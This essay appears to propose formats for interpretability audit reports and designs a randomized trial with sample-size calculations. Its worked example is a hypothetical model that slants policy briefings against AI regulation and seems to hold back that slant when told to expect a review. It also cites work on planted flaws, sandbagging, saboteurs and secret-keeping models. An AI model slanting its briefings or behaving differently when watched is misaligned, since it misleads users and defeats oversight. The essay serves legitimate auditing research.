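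All the facts are there, but the auditor has to notice that the sentences about a colleague's review matter more than most of the others. A form with fields only makes the numbers easier to find and compare:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | Slants briefings against AI regulation |
| Slanted briefings, AI bills | 41 of 60 |
| Slanted briefings, other bills | 14 of 60 |
| Internal feature | "Criticism of regulation" |
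| Feature active, AI bills | 44 of 60 |
| Feature active, other bills | 15 of 60 |
| Slanted answers, original prompts | 68% |
| Slanted answers, "aviation" instead of AI | 24% |
| Slanted answers, new bill number | 67% |
| Feature switched off | Not done |
| Feature label wrong | 9 of 40 passages |
| Not examined | Other languages, longer conversations, other layers |

The nine prompts that mentioned a review have disappeared, because no field asks about them. A mixed form would begin with a short conclusion in prose:

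> The model almost certainly slants its briefings against AI regulation (95%). The slant nearly disappears when we tell the model to expect a review, so our tests may understate it. We do not know whether the internal feature we found causes the slant.

The fields would follow:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model slants briefings against a bill more often when the bill concerns AI. |
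| Evidence | Slanted briefings: 41 of 60 on AI bills, 14 of 60 on others. Feature "criticism of regulation" active: 44 of 60 and 15 of 60. |
| Causal test | Slanted answers: 68% with the original prompts, 24% with "aviation" instead of AI, 67% with a new bill number. Feature switched off: not done. |
| Known error rate | The feature's label was wrong in 9 of 40 passages, which described a regulation without criticizing it. |
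| Not examined | Other languages, longer conversations, other layers |
| Anything unexpected | Nine AI prompts mentioned a review. Only one of those briefings was slanted, but the feature was active in eight. |
| Raw data | Links to all 120 briefings, the nine review prompts and the 40 passages |

The unexpected result could mean that the model holds back criticism when it expects a check, or that the feature responds to the subject of regulation, as it did in nine of the 40 passages. An auditor is more likely to think of the second explanation if the report gives the error rate near the unexpected result.

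### Evidence for each part of the mixed form

No study has tested this form as a whole, and some parts have much better support than others:

| Part | Finding behind it | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Short conclusion | Staff in neonatal care chose better actions from written summaries than from graphs. | That a summary also helps readers who have the fields |
| Claim and evidence in separate fields | Joshi and colleagues found that about half of claims had wording stronger than their methods. | That separating the two helps a reader notice |
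| Causal test | NLA descriptions stated the cause for only 0.6% of true claims in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. | That auditors will use the result correctly |
| Known error rate | Lek and colleagues found that the source text did not support most claims in NLA descriptions. | That the number makes auditors more careful only where they should be |
| What was not examined | Readers of prostate reports made many more mistakes when a "Not applicable" line was missing. | Only that the result carries over from pathology |
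| Open field | A radiologist using a template missed three findings that free-text reports had included. | That writers will use the field and readers will give it enough weight |
| Links to raw data | A human auditor identified three saboteurs by reading conversations, when an agent's summary had flagged one. | That other auditors will open the links |

The causal test field should state exactly what the analyst changed. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. In the briefing example, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "aviation" provides causal evidence about the bill's subject. The evidence about the feature is only correlational, so "not done" is an important answer. Orgad and colleagues add that a good intervention should leave unrelated behavior unchanged. If switching off the feature also made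 the model worse at summarizing tax bills, the feature would probably affect more than criticism of regulation.

Karvonen and colleagues paid roughly $1 to $2 for each automated investigation, which typically tried 5 to 15 prompt edits. Cost is therefore seldom a good reason for an analyst to leave this part of the field empty.

The error rate has to measure how often the tool's statements are wrong, which an NLA's reconstruction score doesn't do. Denamganaï describes an early tool of this type whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations more accurately. An auditor who saw "95.7%" in the error field would probably think the descriptions were almost always true. A test on the same model would give a more relevant number. Lek and colleagues tested the released NLA for Llama 3.3 70B, the model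 on which Sheshadri and colleagues based their main experiments, and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76.4% of the NLA's claims.

The analyst's own check is even more relevant, but it covers only 40 passages. With nine errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%, so the field should give the number of errors and the number of passages, not just the percentage.

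Analysts usually leave many layers and tokens unexamined. Bazzani and Mossing say that running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. They also found that for six of their secret-keeping models, an NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on. An auditor who reads "no sign of concealment" needs to know which layers and which parts of the conversation the analyst examined.

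Links to raw data could make auditors trust a report more, even if they never open the links. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a chatbot's claims about data with citations to the steps of the analysis, with computer code, or with no explanation. The researchers expected both kinds of explanation to make the claims seem more accurate, and links in audit reports might have a similar effect. Links are still worth including because without them nobody can check whether a claim follows from its evidence. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) makes such checks part of a standard method for reviewing interpretability research.

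A conclusion can also contradict the fields below it. In LELEX's sample structured report, a new growth at the liver is "suspicious for metastasis" in the findings but "consistent with metastasis" in the conclusion. The comparison scan is listed as an MRI from August 2022, but the conclusion refers to a CT scan from December. Even so, 24 of the 27 panelists thought the structured report was better for guiding decisions than the free-text version. Someone other than the writer should check the conclusion against the fields before the auditor receives the report.

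### Arguments for prose alone and fields alone

Prose alone might be good enough. Medical students with a report in front of them found facts about as quickly and accurately in prose as in a structured version. Residents who dictated stroke reports passed on more of what they had just heard than those who used menus. Prose also keeps together facts that only make sense together, such as the neutral briefings and the feature that stayed active. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which items matter, an advantage in a field that changes as fast as interpretability. Lan and colleagues consider the objection that standards could be restrictive or premature, and propose keeping them minimal and open to revision.

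But readers easily overlook what prose leaves out. If the analyst forgot to say that nobody had switched off the feature, an auditor could easily assume that someone had. An empty field in a structured report would show the omission.

With fields alone, readers can't skip the evidence and go straight to the verdict. Some physicians in the French survey said they frequently read only a report's conclusion, and auditors could do the same with a mixed form. A confident conclusion may also mislead experts. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained models would do but misled stronger models with specific claims that were often wrong. Fields also make it easier to compare 50 models or search their reports by computer.

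The drawback is that auditors have to combine a dozen answers into a verdict on their own, and this is the step where lists did the most harm in the experiments on financial fraud. The auditor in the briefing example would also lack the most revealing fact. A designer who distrusts conclusions could solve that second problem by adding an open field, and still leave out the prose at the top.

### Designing the trial

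A trial should first compare prose with the mixed form, since both can hold every finding. Because a fields-only report has to leave some findings out, a trial that used one would measure the effect of missing information as well as layout.

For each model, one analyst would list the findings. One writer would turn the list into a prose report, another would turn it into a report in the mixed form, and a third person would check that every fact appeared in both. The researchers would assign each auditor at random to one format for all ten reports. Schröppel also showed each participant only one format. Showing everyone both would require fewer people, but auditors who had learned from the mixed form to look for an error rate might then look for one in the prose.

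The ten reports could be divided like this:

| | All claims true | One false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no flaw | 2 | 2 |
| Flaw that a field asks about | 2 | 1 |
| Flaw that only the open field can hold | 2 | 1 |

The trial includes models with no flaw to test whether a format makes auditors suspect everything. It includes flaws outside the named fields to test whether the mixed form draws auditors' attention away from anything those fields don't cover, as the incomplete fault tree did with the mechanics.

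The false claims should be mistakes a tool actually made. Lek and colleagues' judge had to quote the source text whenever it labeled a claim as supported or contradicted. The researchers could choose claims that the text contradicts, because a claim that the text merely fails to support might still be true. An NLA might, for example, describe the request for a briefing as coming from a lobbying firm when the prompt names the parliament's research office. An auditor who believed this could excuse the slant as what the client wanted. Both versions of the report would contain the mistake in the same words.

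The trial could use models with planted flaws, because researchers would know the right answers. Sheshadri and colleagues have released such models, but they warn that they did not remove the original model's oddities. An auditor might therefore correctly report a fault in a model that was supposed to have none. Reviewers who don't know which format the auditor used should decide such cases. Since tools may find planted flaws more easily than natural ones, the trial should also include some natural flaws whose causes researchers have confirmed by editing prompts.

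*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a useful procedure for the proposed trial to follow. Participants who failed a comprehension check twice had to leave before the researchers assigned anyone to a group, so the check could not remove more people from one group than from another. The others practiced with feedback, then saw the test cases in random order and received no feedback on them. In the proposed trial, both groups should also get equal training in their respective report formats. All auditors would keep the report open and have access to the same sample of conversations with the model.

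#### What to measure

For each model, auditors would say whether they would approve it, name any flaw they found, and estimate the probability that their verdict was right. Their verdict would count as correct if they named the real flaw or approved a model that had none.

The researchers should report hits (flaws correctly named) and false alarms (harmless models rejected) separately. Suppose auditors given prose name three of the six flaws and reject two of the four harmless models, for five correct verdicts. If the mixed form makes them much more suspicious, they might name five flaws but reject all four harmless models, which also gives five correct verdicts.

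Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the results. If auditors are well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence will be correct. To encourage honest answers, the researchers could pay auditors according to a penalty for each verdict:

penalty = (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. An auditor who is 70% sure gets an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, by saying 70%. Saying 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. The trial should not set a threshold for auditors to reach, because a threshold probably led the team in the sandbagging game to exaggerate.

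The trial would time auditors from when they open a report to when they give a verdict. The software should also record which links auditors open, to show whether any gain came from the raw data or from the page itself.

### How many auditors the trial needs

We assume that auditors given prose reports reach the correct verdict 50% of the time, and that a useful format would raise this to 65%. An auditor who approved every model would be right 40% of the time, so 50% would be a modest score.

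The number of verdicts needed for each format, if all of them were independent, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

As in the estimates for the reading experiments, 1.96 and 0.84 stand for the 5% threshold and 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. The expression in square brackets measures how much single verdicts vary by chance. For a share p of correct verdicts, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.2275 at 65%, or 0.4775 together. The difference to be detected is 0.15, and its square is 0.0225. The trial therefore needs 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 verdicts per format.

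Because the difference is squared, small improvements are expensive to detect. A rise from 50% to 60% would require about 385 verdicts per format.

Ten verdicts from one auditor are not independent, however. A skilled auditor will tend to get most of them right and a careless one will tend to get most of them wrong, so ten verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of ten people. The correction is

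multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of verdicts per auditor and r is the correlation between verdicts by the same auditor. With ten verdicts and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The trial therefore needs 167 × 1.9, or about 318 verdicts per format. At ten verdicts each, that is 32 auditors per format and 64 in all.

The correlation of 0.1 is another assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

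| Verdicts per auditor | Correlation | Multiplier | Auditors per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 47 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 25 |

If each auditor read 20 reports instead of ten, the trial would need only seven fewer auditors per format, and tired auditors might read the last reports carelessly. The researchers could estimate the correlation in a small pilot before deciding how many auditors to recruit.

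These numbers are for the overall share of correct verdicts. The trial would be less precise about false alarms, because each auditor sees only four harmless models. Thirty-two auditors would give 128 verdicts on harmless models per format, equivalent to about 98 independent verdicts after the correction. The trial could then reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. If false alarms are the main concern, the trial needs more auditors or more harmless models.

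The calculation also assumes that the choice of models doesn't matter, which would be risky if everyone read the same ten reports. The researchers could prepare 40 models and give each auditor a different selection, so that eight people in each group judged each model. If the mixed form helped with only three of the 40, they would have reason to doubt that it helps in general.

A larger trial could add one group with the fields-only form and another with only the conversations. The conversations-only group would show whether any report on the model's internals helps at all. Comparing the mixed form with three alternatives makes a false positive more likely, so each comparison needs a stricter significance threshold. Dividing the 5% threshold by three raises the required sample to 43 auditors per group, or 172 in all.

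The two-group trial is feasible if students can take part. Sixty-four people recruited through university courses began the survey in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which asked which explanation format best helped them evaluate AI outputs. Finding 64 professional auditors would be much harder, since METR has only six people working inside Anthropic. But at 15 minutes per report, the trial would take 160 hours of reading, the same amount of time the team in the sandbagging game spent on its first phase.
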